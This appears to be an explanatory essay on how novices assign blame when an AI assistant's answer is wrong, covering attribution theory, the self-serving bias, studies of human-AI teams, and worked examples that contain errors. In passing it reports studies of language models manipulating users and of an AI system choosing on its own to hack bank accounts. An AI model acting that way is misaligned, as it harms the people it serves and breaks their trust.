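# When Novices Blame Themselves for an AI Assistant's Errors

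## Assisted tasks, failure and blame: the basic ideas

An AI assistant is a program, usually built on a large language model, that answers requests in ordinary language with advice, text or code. People often turn to one for tasks they know little about, and some of its answers are wrong. When a task fails, the person has to explain why, and psychologists call this explanation an attribution. The person may attribute the failure to the assistant, to themselves, or to both. Self-blame means attributing it to their own ability, their effort or the way they worded the request.

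The running example is an invented case. The new treasurer of a small sports club keeps the year's spending in a spreadsheet, one payment to a row, with the category in column B and the amount in column C. He asks an assistant for a formula that adds up the travel costs, and it gives him `=SUMIF(B2:B50,"Travel",C2:C50)`, which adds the amounts in rows 2 to 50 wherever the category is "Travel". His list runs to row 64, so the formula leaves out the last 14 rows. It gives £930, but the club's bank statement shows £1,180 spent on travel. He concludes that he must have asked badly.

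He has a small point, since he never mentioned how long the list was. But the assistant did not ask, and it could have supplied a formula that covers the whole column. The treasurer is a novice with both spreadsheets and AI assistants. An accountant who had never used a chatbot would spot the "50" at a glance. Someone who used chatbots every day but had never opened a spreadsheet would know that assistants make confident mistakes, but would still have trouble finding this one.

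### The stages of a failure

A person can respond to a failure like this in five stages. They notice that something is wrong, locate the fault, decide what or who caused it, revise their confidence in themselves and in the assistant, and then act by rewording the request, repairing the formula, giving up, or telling somebody. People do not always follow this order. The treasurer settled on a cause without finding the fault, so he had no evidence from the formula for or against his explanation.

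Failures can be hard to notice. In *The Design of Everyday Things*, a standard book on why people struggle with ordinary objects, Don Norman (2013) uses "Gulf of Evaluation" for the effort it takes to work out what state a device is in and whether an action achieved its goal. A person has to perceive what happened, interpret it, and compare it with what they wanted. The comparison is easy when a drawer stays shut. But a wrong formula that returns £930 looks just like a correct one, and the treasurer could check the figure only because he had the bank statement to hand.

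Without the statement, he would have entered £930 in the accounts and thought no more about it. People don't blame themselves or anything else for an error they don't notice. The error may still do harm, because the treasurer could assume the formula is correct and use it again next year. Research on worked examples (problems shown with their solutions) deals with how learners take in wrong steps. Any study that asks people whom they blame for a failure leaves out everyone who didn't notice one.

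The treasurer knows that something went wrong but not what caused it. The total would be too low if a range stopped too early, a category were misspelt, or an amount were typed as "45 pounds", which the spreadsheet treats as text and skips. He may also have worded his request poorly. *Who's the Leader* (2025), a study of novices who used ChatGPT to debug machine-learning code, notes that users struggle to put their intent into prompts, and some of its participants wanted to see examples of good queries. People in this position don't always decide who is at fault. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), which examined how users respond to manipulative behaviour by language models, one participant said, "I don't know who to blame - it just feels wrong." A few others blamed nobody. Those participants were reacting to manipulation rather than a failed task, but they faced much the same difficulty.

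Suppose, finally, that a friend points to the "50" in the formula. The source of the error is now known, and the remaining question is who was responsible. Should the treasurer have checked the range, or should the assistant have asked how long the list was? Experiments that use written scenarios usually start at this point, because the researchers tell participants what each party did, a description the treasurer did not have.

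### Attribution theory

This field builds on the psychologist Fritz Heider's 1958 observation that people see the result of an action as depending partly on the person and partly on the surroundings. Bernard Weiner and others developed this idea, and Weiner's *An Attributional Theory of Achievement Motivation and Emotion* (1985) sorted the causes people give for success and failure by three properties.

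The first dimension is locus, Heider's distinction between causes inside the person and causes outside. Weiner and his co-workers added stability in 1971, because some internal causes last (aptitude) while others come and go (effort, mood). Controllability came next, because effort and mood both vary, but a person can decide to try harder and cannot simply decide to be in a better mood.

Applied to the spreadsheet, the scheme separates explanations that might otherwise all pass as "blaming somebody".

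| The treasurer's explanation | Locus | Stability | Can he change it? | Likely next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I am bad at this" | Internal | Stable | No | Gives up, or hands the accounts to someone else |
| "I worded it badly" | Internal | Unstable | Yes | Rewords the request |
| "The assistant slipped this time" | External | Unstable | No | Asks again |
| "The assistant can't do spreadsheets" | External | Stable | No | Stops asking it for formulas |

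"I am bad at this" and "I worded it badly" both express self-blame, but they differ in stability, or how lasting the cause seems. On Weiner's account, people who attribute a failure to a lasting cause expect to fail again, wherever that cause lies, while those who attribute it to a passing cause can expect a better result next time. Earlier researchers had thought that these expectations depended on locus, or whether the cause is internal or external. Weiner argued that they had confused locus with stability, since skill is both internal and lasting while luck is both external and changeable.

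People who blame a failure on low ability tend to feel shame, which is associated with withdrawal, while those who blame it on lack of effort tend to feel guilt, which is associated with trying again. Weiner gives the example of a boy who plays badly in a baseball game, decides that he is "not any good at baseball", and skips the next game. Blaming a failure on one's own poor wording is a milder form of self-blame than either. Wording belongs with what Weiner calls strategy, and he points out that nobody knowingly uses a bad strategy, so such a failure does not carry the personal responsibility that laziness does.

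Weiner cites research on a situation similar to the treasurer's, in which people ask for something and don't get it. People who tried to recruit blood donors and were refused kept trying longer, and expected more success, if they blamed a poor approach than if they blamed an inability to persuade others. In training studies, persistence also rose when researchers led people to attribute failure to too little effort, the wrong strategy or a temporary outside obstacle instead of low ability.

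Weiner conceded in 1985 that none of the studies linking stability to expectations was definitive, since the data could often be read in other ways. Many of the studies also asked students about imaginary exams or projects. Much later, in *The Contributions of an Attribution Approach to Emotion and Motivation*, Weiner called the core findings "definitively replicable". This is the theory's own author assessing it, though the pattern does recur across a wide range of tasks. The scheme is also limited because how a cause is classified depends on the person judging it. A treasurer who thinks spreadsheets can be learned in a month may say "I am bad at this" and not be discouraged at all.

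The theory describes what follows from believing in a cause, whether or not the belief is true. Believing "I worded it badly" keeps the treasurer trying, which is good, but it also leads him to fix the wrong thing. He may rewrite his request three times, more politely and at greater length, and get a formula that stops at row 50 each time. After that, the hopeful explanation becomes harder to believe, and "I am bad at this" is the obvious replacement. A more accurate explanation, "the formula doesn't reach the end of my list", would have shown him what to fix.

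### The self-serving bias

A large body of research suggests that the treasurer's self-blame should be unusual. People tend to credit themselves for successes and blame something else for failures, a pattern known as the self-serving bias. Drivers, for instance, blame accidents on the weather or other motorists and credit their own skill for narrow escapes.

Mezulis, Abramson and colleagues (2004), in *Is There a Universal Positivity Bias in Attributions*, pooled 266 studies of this pattern and found an average effect of d = 0.96. People's explanations of good and bad events differed by almost one standard deviation in the self-flattering direction, which is large by the usual conventions of psychology. On this evidence, we would expect the treasurer to have blamed the assistant.

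However, the effect varies widely between groups. In the same analysis, it was 1.05 in American samples, 0.30 in Asian samples and 0.21 among people with depression. Heine and Hamamura (2007) pooled cross-cultural comparisons and found a clear bias in Westerners (d = 0.87) but none in East Asians (d = –0.01). Whether the bias is weak or absent in East Asia, findings from American participants may not hold for beginners everywhere.

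Expectations matter more for novices. *Exploring Causes of the Self-serving Bias* (Shepperd, Malone and Sweeny, 2008) traces part of the bias to people's usual expectation that they will succeed. Failure then surprises them, and they look for a cause. They tend to overlook their own ability, because it was their reason for expecting success. People who expect to do badly show less of the bias and sometimes reverse it, although according to the review, people with a poor general view of themselves mostly show a weaker bias rather than a reversed one. Early studies seemed to show that men had more of the bias than women, but the difference depended on the task. When researchers chose tasks at which women expected to excel and men did not, women showed more of it.

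A treasurer who dreaded the spreadsheet from the start is therefore unlikely to show the self-serving bias. Assisted tasks may add a complication that Shepperd and colleagues do not discuss. If he expected to succeed because he thought the assistant was clever, then by the same logic he would look for the cause of a failure in himself rather than in the assistant.

### Norman on false self-blame

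The best-known account of people who wrongly blame themselves comes from design. While Norman was renting a furnished house in England, the landlady came back for some papers and could not open the top drawer of a metal filing cabinet. Norman wiggled the drawer, twisted the front panel and finally banged it with his hand, and it slid open. "I am so bad at mechanical things," she said. Norman thought the fault lay in the old cabinet, not in her. Unlike her, he had a rough idea of how the cabinet worked. He thought that a mechanism held the drawer shut and had probably slipped out of line, which gave him something to try next. He admits that he had no evidence the blow had realigned the mechanism.

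The treasurer lacks the same thing. He doesn't know how a formula selects its rows, so he has nothing to test, and the only part of the process he understands is the sentence he typed. People may be more likely to blame themselves with an assistant than with a drawer, because an assistant takes instructions in ordinary words, and they could always have worded them differently.

Norman noticed that people are especially likely to blame themselves when they believe that everyone else manages. This fits Weiner's scheme, in which people consider how others perform when they look for a cause, as the boy in the baseball example does when he sees his team-mates playing well. Norman describes a "conspiracy of silence" that reinforces the belief. When many people have trouble with a device and each takes the fault to be their own, nobody wants to admit it, so each of them sees only others who appear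 to manage.

A computer company once asked Norman to evaluate a new product. He kept pressing the Return key when he needed the Enter key, which wiped out his last few minutes of work. The designer told him that nobody else had ever complained. When the two of them asked employees who had used the system for months, the employees said they often made the same mistake. The company had encouraged them to report every problem, and they did report when the system stopped working or behaved strangely. They didn't report the key mix-up because they had been told which key to press and blamed themselves for getting it wrong.

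Norman knows that this runs against the normal pattern, in which people blame their surroundings for their own failures. He suggests that the explanation may be learned helplessness, in which people decide after a few failures that they cannot do something, stop trying, and so never find out otherwise. His whole account rests on observation and anecdote, not experiment. He did not compare people who used a faulty device with people who used a sound one, or count how many blamed the device. His work also brought him to people who were having trouble, so he was unlikely to meet those who blamed the machine and moved on. And he already believed that most "human error" is really poor design, which inclined him to call self-blame false. The filing cabinet example shows that false self-blame happens, but not how often.

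### Kinds of blame

"Whose fault was it?" can mean at least three different questions, and the treasurer might answer each one differently.

The treasurer's request and the assistant's choice of range both helped cause the wrong total. The formula would probably have been right if he had mentioned that the list ran to row 64. Responsibility for checking is a separate matter. The treasurer signs the accounts, so a club member could fairly say that checking the total was his job even if the assistant made the mistake. Whether he was morally at fault is a further question. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012) propose that when someone causes harm without meaning to, people ask whether that person should have prevented it and then whether they could have. Perhaps the treasurer should have checked the range, but it is doubtful that he could have, because "B2:B50" meant nothing to him.

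People easily move from thinking that someone caused a failure to blaming them for it. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) cites NHS England guidance that advises investigators of patient-safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" because it is so closely tied to blame. The paper considers this less of a worry once we remember that causing something is necessary for moral responsibility but not enough for it. When the treasurer says "I must have asked badly", he is strictly talking about cause, and he may or may not also feel that he has done something wrong.

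Studies of blame do not all measure the same one of these:

- Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, had mock jurors divide "legally relevant fault" in percentages, after yes-or-no questions about cause, obligation and capacity that they took from Malle's work.
- Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams*, used a scale of responsibility from 0 to 100.
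- *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) treats causality, blame and foreseeability as separate judgements.

The notion of responsibility that researchers ask about can change what they find. In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021) asked people about eight such notions in bail decisions. People rated AI and human agents about equally on cause and blame, but gave the humans more of the duty to carry out and oversee the task. A researcher who had asked only about blame would have reported no difference.

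Lima's respondents and Nguyen's mock jurors were also judging other people, while the treasurer was judging himself. Norman remarks that people tend to explain their own odd behaviour by their circumstances and other people's by character, so how others judge the treasurer is weak evidence of how he would judge himself.

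## Whom people blame when work with an AI goes wrong

If the self-serving bias applies when people work with computers, most people in the treasurer's position would blame the assistant, and his belief that he asked badly would be unusual. Researchers have tested this since the 1990s, first with desktop computers and later with robots and chatbots. Some found the bias and some found the opposite, partly because they studied very different failures.

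### When users blame the computer

In *Are Computers Scapegoats*, Moon and Nass (1998) studied when users blame a computer for a bad outcome and credit it for a good one. Eighty people worked with a computer, and the researchers varied the outcome, the user's control over it, and whether the computer's "personality" resembled the user's own. (A program's wording can make it seem assertive or timid, for example.) After a bad outcome, people who had worked with a similar computer blamed it less, and themselves more, than people who had worked with a dissimilar one. After a good outcome, they gave the computer more credit. People with more control attributed both good and bad outcomes more to themselves.

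People who use a chatbot seem to have plenty of control, because they write the request and can rewrite it as often as they like. If Moon and Nass are right, they should hold themselves responsible more readily than people who press a button and wait. But the treasurer had less control than it seemed, since the assistant chose the rows after he worded the request. The experiment also doesn't show that anyone blamed themselves more than the computer, because one group of users can blame themselves more than another group does and still mostly blame the machine.

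In *Do We Blame it on the Machine?*, Jia, Wu and Sundar (2022) sent 31 students on a treasure hunt with a phone navigation app and encouraged them to think of it as an intelligent teammate. Afterwards, the researchers told some students that they had ranked first out of 74 players and others that they had ranked 68th, regardless of how they had done. Being told they had lost did not significantly change how students explained the result, although the difference in how they rated their own part was close to significant (p = .06). Less sociable students held themselves more responsible for the outcome after winning than after losing, as the self-serving bias predicts. Among more sociable students, this difference was weaker or reversed.

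The experiment had so few participants that it could have missed even a fairly strong bias. It also asked about blame only indirectly, by having the students rate whether they "had control over the game process" and whether the app "deliberately acted in the given way". A student who thought the app had picked a slow route by mistake would have disagreed that it acted deliberately, and the experiment would have counted that as holding the app less responsible.

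### Failures by service robots

The clearest reversal of the bias appears in *Service Robots* (Jörling, Böhm and Paluch, 2019), in which participants read scenarios about robots that serve customers. When a robot acted more autonomously, people felt less in control of it and took less responsibility for good outcomes, but no less for bad ones. A sense of ownership explained the difference, because people who thought of the robot as theirs felt responsible for what went wrong however little control they had. When they could interrupt the robot, they felt more in control and took more responsibility for good outcomes.

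Meyer, Schwede and colleagues (2023), in *Users taking the blame?*, found the usual self-serving bias with robots that belonged to someone else. They asked 325 people to imagine feeling ill, going to a doctor's office, and describing their symptoms to a humanoid robot, shown in a still picture. The robot either gave a diagnosis, said that it could not, or passed them to a human doctor who gave one. Participants then rated their own responsibility for the outcome on a seven-point scale. The average was 3.95 when the robot succeeded, 2.61 when it failed, and 3.14 when a doctor took over.

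The researchers repeated the experiment with 249 people and a robot that recommended treatments at a dermatologist's office. People again rated their own responsibility lower after a failure (2.07) than after a success (3.65). This time the researchers also asked about the robot and the firm. The firm's responsibility rose from 4.61 after a success to 5.66 after a failure, while the robot's rose only from 4.63 to 5.03, a difference that could be due to chance. Meyer and colleagues conclude that people shifted the blame to the firm, but after a failure people still rated the robot's responsibility more than twice as high as their own.

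The patients in these stories had little reason to blame themselves, because they only described their symptoms and the robot told them it had failed. The treasurer, however, wrote the request that produced his formula and had no sign that the formula was wrong. Ownership may also matter. A robot in a doctor's office plainly belongs to the practice, but someone who has used the same chatbot for a year may come to think of it as theirs, in which case Jörling and colleagues' finding would apply.

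In both experiments, people who took more responsibility for the outcome were more willing to use the robot again. Meyer and colleagues suggest that taking responsibility makes people feel in control. If so, companies have little commercial reason to correct customers who wrongly blame themselves.

### An AI teammate and a human teammate

The strongest recent case that people blame themselves comes from Nyilasy and colleagues, who ran four experiments with 1,801 online participants. They expected people to take more responsibility for a mistake when their teammate was an AI system rather than another person.

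In the first experiment, 302 people imagined working at a bank in a two-member team that processed and approved loan applications and set the loan amounts. Half had an AI system as their teammate and half had a human colleague. Customers then complained of discrimination, and an internal audit found the team responsible. Participants were not told which member had made the mistake. They rated their own responsibility on a slider from 0 ("I am not responsible") to 100 ("I am responsible"). The average rating was 47.81 among those with an AI teammate and 40.81 among those with a human teammate, a small difference (d = 0.24).

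The later experiments kept the bank setting but changed the details. Participants answered questions about their own responsibility in some experiments and about a fictional employee's in others.

| Experiment | Whose responsibility | With an AI teammate | With a human teammate | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: discrimination | Participant's own | 47.81 | 40.81 | 0.24 |
| 2: falsified financial information | Employee's | 64.59 | 51.42 | 0.71 |
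| 2: wrong file numbers | Employee's | 64.96 | 53.83 | 0.60 |
| 3: loans beyond clients' means | Participant's own | 58.85 | 48.49 | 0.52 |
| 4: discrimination | Participant's own | 55.64 | 45.30 | 0.46 |
| 4: discrimination | Employee's | 64.10 | 55.08 | 0.40 |

The seriousness of the mistake made little difference. The pattern was much the same for falsified records as for misnumbered files, which only made another team work some overtime.

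Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to perceived autonomy, or how free each teammate seems to be to choose what to do. They argue that people see an AI system as limited by its makers and instructions, and the human as able to question or overrule its recommendations, so they hold the human responsible when nobody knows who made the mistake. In the second experiment, participants rated the employee as more autonomous when he worked with an AI system than with a human colleague (about 71 against 53 on a 100-point scale). This difference accounted statistically for 5.33 of the 12.15 points by which an AI teammate raised the employee's responsibility rating, leaving more than half of the effect unexplained. Participants also rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so some may have judged the employee freer because they had just held him responsible.

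The other two experiments tested rival explanations and supported neither. One is that AI might make employees feel replaceable, so they take responsibility for mistakes to prove their worth. But participants with an AI teammate felt no more threatened than the others, and those who did feel threatened took less responsibility. The other is that people excuse an AI system because it seems to lack a mind. Participants did rate the AI system as having less of a mind, but these ratings did not predict how they assigned responsibility.

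The firm result is that participants took more responsibility with an AI teammate than with a human one. The figures do not show that people generally blame themselves more than the AI. If 50 on the slider means an even split, participants with a human teammate put themselves slightly below it every time, a mild self-serving bias. Those with an AI teammate averaged just below 50 in the first experiment and above it in the third and fourth. Their answers also varied more. In the first experiment, the standard deviation was 33 points with an AI teammate and 24 with a human one, so the AI group's average of 47.81 probably combines people who took most of the responsibility with people who took very little.

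Nyilasy and colleagues regard an even split as the rational answer because the story gave participants no reason to think they had done anything wrong. This is disputable, because a loan officer who works with an AI system may have a duty to check its output. A participant who chose 60 may have been thinking of that duty, since the question asked who was responsible, which covers more than who caused the mistake.

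The research was set in an imagined bank, where the mistakes harmed other people. The researchers did not recruit novices, and no participant had carried out a task, seen it fail and wondered why. Wronging a loan applicant raises a moral question, whereas a wrong total in a spreadsheet is more likely to make someone doubt their competence, and they can look for evidence in the spreadsheet.

### Students who used ChatGPT

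Students who made real mistakes with ChatGPT appear to have done the opposite. In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, Ren (2026) gave 342 undergraduates at a Chinese university 24 multiple-choice questions on reasoning, reading data and judging the credibility of information. A third of the students worked alone. The rest answered each question, consulted ChatGPT for up to three turns, then gave a final answer. ChatGPT recommended the right option about two-thirds of the time.

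Half of the students who had ChatGPT also had to respond to three questions before settling on an answer: what their own reason for it was, which part of ChatGPT's explanation rested on evidence rather than fluent wording, and "What would make me reject the ChatGPT recommendation?" After each task, students learned whether they were right and rated from 1 to 7 how much the outcome was due to their ability, their effort, the AI's advice and the difficulty of the task.

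Ren averaged ability and effort into an internal score, averaged AI advice and difficulty into an external score, and combined them into an index of self-serving bias:

index = ½ × [(internal − external, after right answers) + (external − internal, after wrong answers)]

On an index from −6 to 6, students get a positive score if they take credit for right answers and blame ChatGPT or the task for wrong ones. The average was small in both groups, at 0.42 among students who used ChatGPT freely and 0.21 among those who answered the reflection questions.

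The index can be positive even if nobody blames the AI, because taking credit for success can be enough to make it so. Suppose a student rates internal causes at 5.4 and external ones at 4.0 after right answers, a difference of 1.4. After wrong answers, the student rates internal causes at 4.8 and external ones at 4.2, which the formula counts as −0.6. This student blames mistakes mainly on ability and effort, yet the index, which averages the two differences, is 0.4, almost exactly the average for free ChatGPT use.

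The relevant ratings are those given after wrong answers, which Ren charts as a heatmap. Ren describes a pattern of students crediting themselves and blaming outside causes, strongest in the group that used ChatGPT freely. In the only comparison on AI advice that the text quantifies, students who used ChatGPT freely blamed its advice for wrong answers 0.46 points more than students who had reflected did. This does not show whether either group blamed the advice more than they blamed themselves.

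The students who blamed ChatGPT more may also have had better reason to. Those who used it freely accepted 62.4% of its wrong recommendations, against 39.7% for those who reflected. A rough calculation from Ren's averages suggests that about three-quarters of the free-use group's wrong answers matched ChatGPT's recommendation, against about half of the reflection group's. The free-use group would therefore have blamed the advice more even if all students had rated the causes of their errors with perfect accuracy, so the index may partly measure accurate judgment rather than bias.

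The reflection questions seemed to improve how students used the advice. Both groups usually followed correct recommendations, so the students who reflected were not simply rejecting everything. They spent about 18 seconds longer on each task and got 75.1% right, compared with 72.4% for students who used the AI freely and 65.8% for students who worked alone. They may also have blamed the AI less because the questions reminded them that accepting its advice was their own decision. Ren suggests this explanation but did not test it.

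One of the reported figures is inconsistent with the others. Ren states that final answers in the free-use group matched ChatGPT's recommendation on 59% of tasks. ChatGPT was wrong on about 34% of tasks, and students followed it on 62.4% of those, or 21% of all tasks. That leaves only 38% of tasks on which they followed correct advice. Even if they answered correctly every time they rejected wrong advice, which adds 13 percentage points, they would have got 51% right instead of the reported 72.4%. The 59% figure is used in a separate measure of how well students recognised their own reliance on ChatGPT, not in the blame index or the acceptance rates, but the mismatch is a reason to treat the paper's numbers with some care.

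### How onlookers divide the blame

Other people's judgements also matter to a novice. For example, a club member may have to decide whether the treasurer or the assistant got the accounts wrong. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, participants read about a user, an AI system and a series of hacked bank accounts. When the user had told the system to make money by hacking, participants rated the user's blame at 86.7 out of 100 and the system's at 47.4. When the user had asked it only to make money and the system chose to hack, they rated the user's blame at 49.7 and the system's at 73.7. The ratings barely changed when the system also chose the goal.

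This seems to conflict with Nyilasy and colleagues, whose participants put most of the responsibility on the employee, but the difference probably comes from what the stories revealed. Participants who read these versions of the hacking story knew whether the user or the system had chosen the harmful method, and they put more of the blame on the one that chose it. The bank stories did not include this information, so participants seem to have assumed that the human made the choices. The choice of method was not the only factor, because participants still blamed the person more (86.5 against 57.2) when the researchers swapped the roles and had the person obey the system's instruction to make money by hacking. The method of measurement also matters. On a single slider between two teammates, any responsibility taken from one goes to the other. The hacking study used a separate scale for each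 party, so participants could blame both heavily.

The treasurer named the goal and the assistant chose the formula's range, so an onlooker who understood the formula might blame the assistant, while one who knew only that the accounts were wrong might blame the treasurer. The comparison is limited because stealing money is a crime, whereas ending the range at row 50 is a slip.

Onlookers may also blame a person for not using control the person had only in theory. Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues (2024), in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, found that people hold a human more responsible for an AI system's mistake when the human could in theory have taken over, even if the human lacked the time or ability to do so, as in some self-driving car crashes. In theory, people could also do nearly every task they give a chatbot themselves. The treasurer could have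 added up the travel payments with a calculator, and his fellow members may hold this against him even though he asked the chatbot so that he wouldn't have to.

Some onlookers expect users to know what an AI system can't do, so they may blame a novice for the same lack of knowledge that made the error hard to see. Participants in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025) judged scenes in which AI systems behaved badly, and often blamed the person in the scene for not understanding the system's limits or for continuing to use it. "I would have actually gone to another model," one said. Others, including some who did not use AI or knew little about it, blamed the programmer or developer.

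Knowing that a company built the system can lead onlookers to blame the user less. In the hacking study, introducing a developer who had skipped safety tests or ignored their results lowered participants' ratings of the user but hardly affected their ratings of the AI. Research on observers has not settled who usually gets more blame. Nguyen and colleagues point to two driving studies that disagree. Awad and colleagues found that when both members of a human-machine driving team made a mistake, people blamed the automated driver less than the human, while Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed automated drivers more than human ones.

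### Knowledge, expectations and gender

None of these experiments compares novices with experts after both have failed at the same task with an AI assistant. The closest study is older and involves no AI. Koch, Müller and Sieverding (2008), in *Women and computers. Effects of stereotype threat on attribution of failure*, gave German students aged 16 to 21 a short computer test. The students had to find a document online, rename it, and save it to a USB memory stick. The last step was impossible because the researchers had not installed the software the stick needed. The researchers then asked the students why this step had failed, and two raters sorted the answers by whether the students attributed the failure to themselves or to the equipment.

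Students who had done better on six earlier questions about practical computer problems were more likely to blame the equipment. Each extra point multiplied the odds by 1.58 (plausible range 1.03 to 2.42). The equipment was in fact at fault, so students who knew more may have been better at recognising a technical fault, rather than just protecting their pride. Students' confidence with computers made no clear difference once the analysis allowed for their knowledge, but confidence and knowledge were correlated, and a sample of 86 is too small to separate their effects well.

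The experiment was designed mainly to test stereotype threat, the pressure people feel when they risk confirming a negative belief about a group they belong to. Before the task, the researchers told some students that women had done worse than men on it, told others that women had done better, and gave the rest no information about gender. Women who had read that women did worse blamed themselves more than men in the same condition (d = 1.24) and more than women who had read nothing about gender (d = 1.12). In the other two conditions, men and women did not differ significantly in how much they blamed themselves.

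Koch and colleagues had expected women to blame themselves even without the discouraging sentence. They cite research by Dickhäuser and Stiensmeier-Pelster in which people imagined that they could not open a file they had saved. Men tended to blame a faulty disk, and women their own lack of knowledge. In Koch and colleagues' real task, this gap appeared only after the researchers had raised the stereotype. This fits Shepperd and colleagues' account, in which people who expect to do badly show less of the self-serving bias. However, the estimate is very uncertain because there were only about 14 women in each condition.

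The same lesson may apply to novices of any gender. A beginner who hears that "everyone can use ChatGPT", and then can't get a working formula out of it, has reason to think the fault is their own. No experiment here tested this, but Norman saw something similar in people who believed that everyone else could manage.

There is even less evidence on whether knowledge of AI affects whom people blame. Gonzalez, Amo and Smith (2026), in *Who Is Responsible When Human-AI Collaboration Fails?*, gave 48 people written scenarios about a human analyst and an AI system working together. After an error, people who rated their own AI expertise more highly blamed the AI more. Before the error, self-rated expertise made no significant difference to how they assigned responsibility. The result is consistent with the memory-stick experiment, but self-rated expertise is not tested knowledge, and the participants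 were dividing responsibility between an analyst and a machine rather than explaining a failure of their own.

The same study found that people who believed automation should work perfectly put less of the blame on the analyst and more on the AI. This counts against the idea that a novice who thinks the assistant is clever will blame himself. High expectations may lead people to blame the assistant when it doesn't meet them. This may depend on whether they can see that the AI made the error. Gonzalez and colleagues' scenarios described a flawed outcome, while the treasurer knew only that his total was too low.

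Frequent use and knowledge may also have opposite effects. Ren's students accepted more wrong advice if they had used generative AI more often, and less if they rated themselves better at evaluating AI output. These results don't show whom the students blamed.

### Real and imagined failures

The table sorts the main findings by the kind of task, whose failure people were judging, and what the researchers learned about expertise.

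| Study | Task | Whose failure | What people did | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon and Nass | Real | Own | Blamed themselves more with a similar computer or more control | No comparison |
| Koch and colleagues | Real | Own | Women blamed themselves more under stereotype threat | More computer knowledge, more blame on the equipment |
| Jia and colleagues | Real | Own | No clear self-serving bias | No comparison |
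| Ren | Real | Own | Small self-serving bias, partly from credit for success | Measured, but not compared on blame |
| Jörling and colleagues | Imagined | Own | Lost credit for good outcomes, kept blame for bad ones | No comparison |
| Meyer and colleagues | Imagined | Own | Shifted blame to the firm | No comparison |
| Nyilasy and colleagues | Imagined | Own and others' | Put more on the human when the teammate was an AI | No comparison |
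| Gonzalez and colleagues | Imagined | Others' | Blamed the AI more if they expected perfection | More self-rated AI expertise, more blame on the AI |
| *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* | Imagined | Others' | Blamed the user more for ordering the hack, and the AI more for choosing it unprompted | No comparison |
| Arnestad and colleagues | Imagined | Others' | Blamed the human more if a manual mode existed | No comparison |

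People sometimes blamed themselves and sometimes shifted blame elsewhere, whether or not the failure was real. In the real tasks, self-blame depended on circumstances such as how much control people had, what they knew, and whether the researchers had given them reason to expect failure. At least two of these apply to the treasurer, who controlled the wording of his request and knew very little about spreadsheets.

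Only Nyilasy and colleagues directly compared how people judge themselves with how they judge someone else. With an AI teammate, participants gave themselves 55.64 points of responsibility and gave a fictional employee called Jo 64.10 for the same mistake. People therefore still protected themselves somewhat, even while accepting more than half of the responsibility, and a researcher who asked only observers would have overestimated how much people blame themselves.

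The two studies that relate expertise to blame both found that people who know more, or think they do, are more likely to blame the machine. The best evidence that people with little knowledge blame themselves more is still the experiment with 86 students and a memory stick. All of those students knew that the task had failed, because the file would not save.

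## What novices learn from worked examples that contain errors

The treasurer's failure was harder to see, and without the bank statement he might have reused the formula next year. A beginner can easily treat an assistant's answer as a worked example for a problem they could not solve alone.

Educational psychologists have studied worked examples since the 1980s, and some have planted errors in them to find out whether learners benefit. Their experiments show fairly well what a beginner needs to reject a wrong step. They show less about what happens when nobody mentions the error, because nearly all the learners knew there was one.

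### Why correct examples help beginners

*Learning from Examples* (Atkinson, Derry and colleagues, 2000) gives a typical worked example. A box holds three red balls and two white ones, and someone draws two balls without putting them back. What is the probability of drawing red first and white second? Step 1 is to count the five balls, three of them red, which gives 3/5. Step 2 is to count the four balls that remain, two of them white, which gives 2/4. Multiplying the two gives 3/10.

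Beginners who study worked examples usually learn a skill better at first than beginners who solve the problems themselves. *Using Worked Examples for Ill-Structured Learning Content* (Renkl, 2023) traces this "worked example effect" to experiments from the 1980s on subjects with clear-cut solutions, such as mathematics. *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues, 2023) pooled 55 studies and found an average effect of g = 0.48, or about half a standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student who studied examples did better than about 68% of those who did not.

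The usual explanation comes from cognitive load theory, which Wesenberg, Krieglstein and colleagues (2022) summarise in *The influence of the order and congruency of correct and erroneous worked examples*. People can hold only a few pieces of information in mind at once. A beginner solving the ball problem without help has to remember the goal, compare it with their progress, and search for an operation that brings them to the goal. The search can take up so much attention that they learn little about the general method, even if they reach the answer. Worked examples remove the need to search, but this helps less as people learn more. People who know the subject well may learn more from solving problems than from reading steps they already know. Researchers call this the expertise reversal effect.

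Learners also have to think about the example. A learner who asks why step 2 has a 4 under the line, and works out that the first ball is still out of the box, has learned something that also applies to playing cards and raffle tickets. Psychologists call this self-explanation. Chen, Mitrovic and Mathews (2016), in *Do Novices and Advanced Students benefit from Erroneous Examples differently?*, cite evidence that students learn more when they explain steps to themselves, but that many don't do so unless prompted. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from errors*, suggest that a finished solution can give students the illusion of understanding it. The treasurer could easily have the same illusion, since a formula that returns a number gives him little reason to ask how it selects rows.

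Prompts do not reliably solve this. In the analysis by Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues, examples with self-explanation prompts helped less than examples without them.

### One wrong line of algebra

In *The Impact of Erroneous Examples on Students' Learning of Equation Solving*, Zhao and Acosta-Tello (2016) used the equation 3 + 2(x + 1) = 7 to show pupils a common mistake in multiplying out a bracket. The table shows the correct and mistaken versions, each worked through to an answer.

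| Line | Correct | With the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 + 2(x + 1) = 7 | 3 + 2(x + 1) = 7 |
| 2 | 3 + 2x + 2 = 7 | 3 + 2x + 1 = 7 |
| 3 | 2x + 5 = 7 | 2x + 4 = 7 |
| 4 | 2x = 2 | 2x = 3 |
| 5 | x = 1 | x = 1.5 |

The error is in line 2. To spot it, a learner must know that the 2 outside the bracket multiplies both the x and the 1. Lines 3 to 5 don't reveal it, because each follows correctly from the line before. A careful beginner could check that 3 and 1 make 4, that 7 minus 4 is 3 and that half of 3 is 1.5, and become more confident in the wrong answer.

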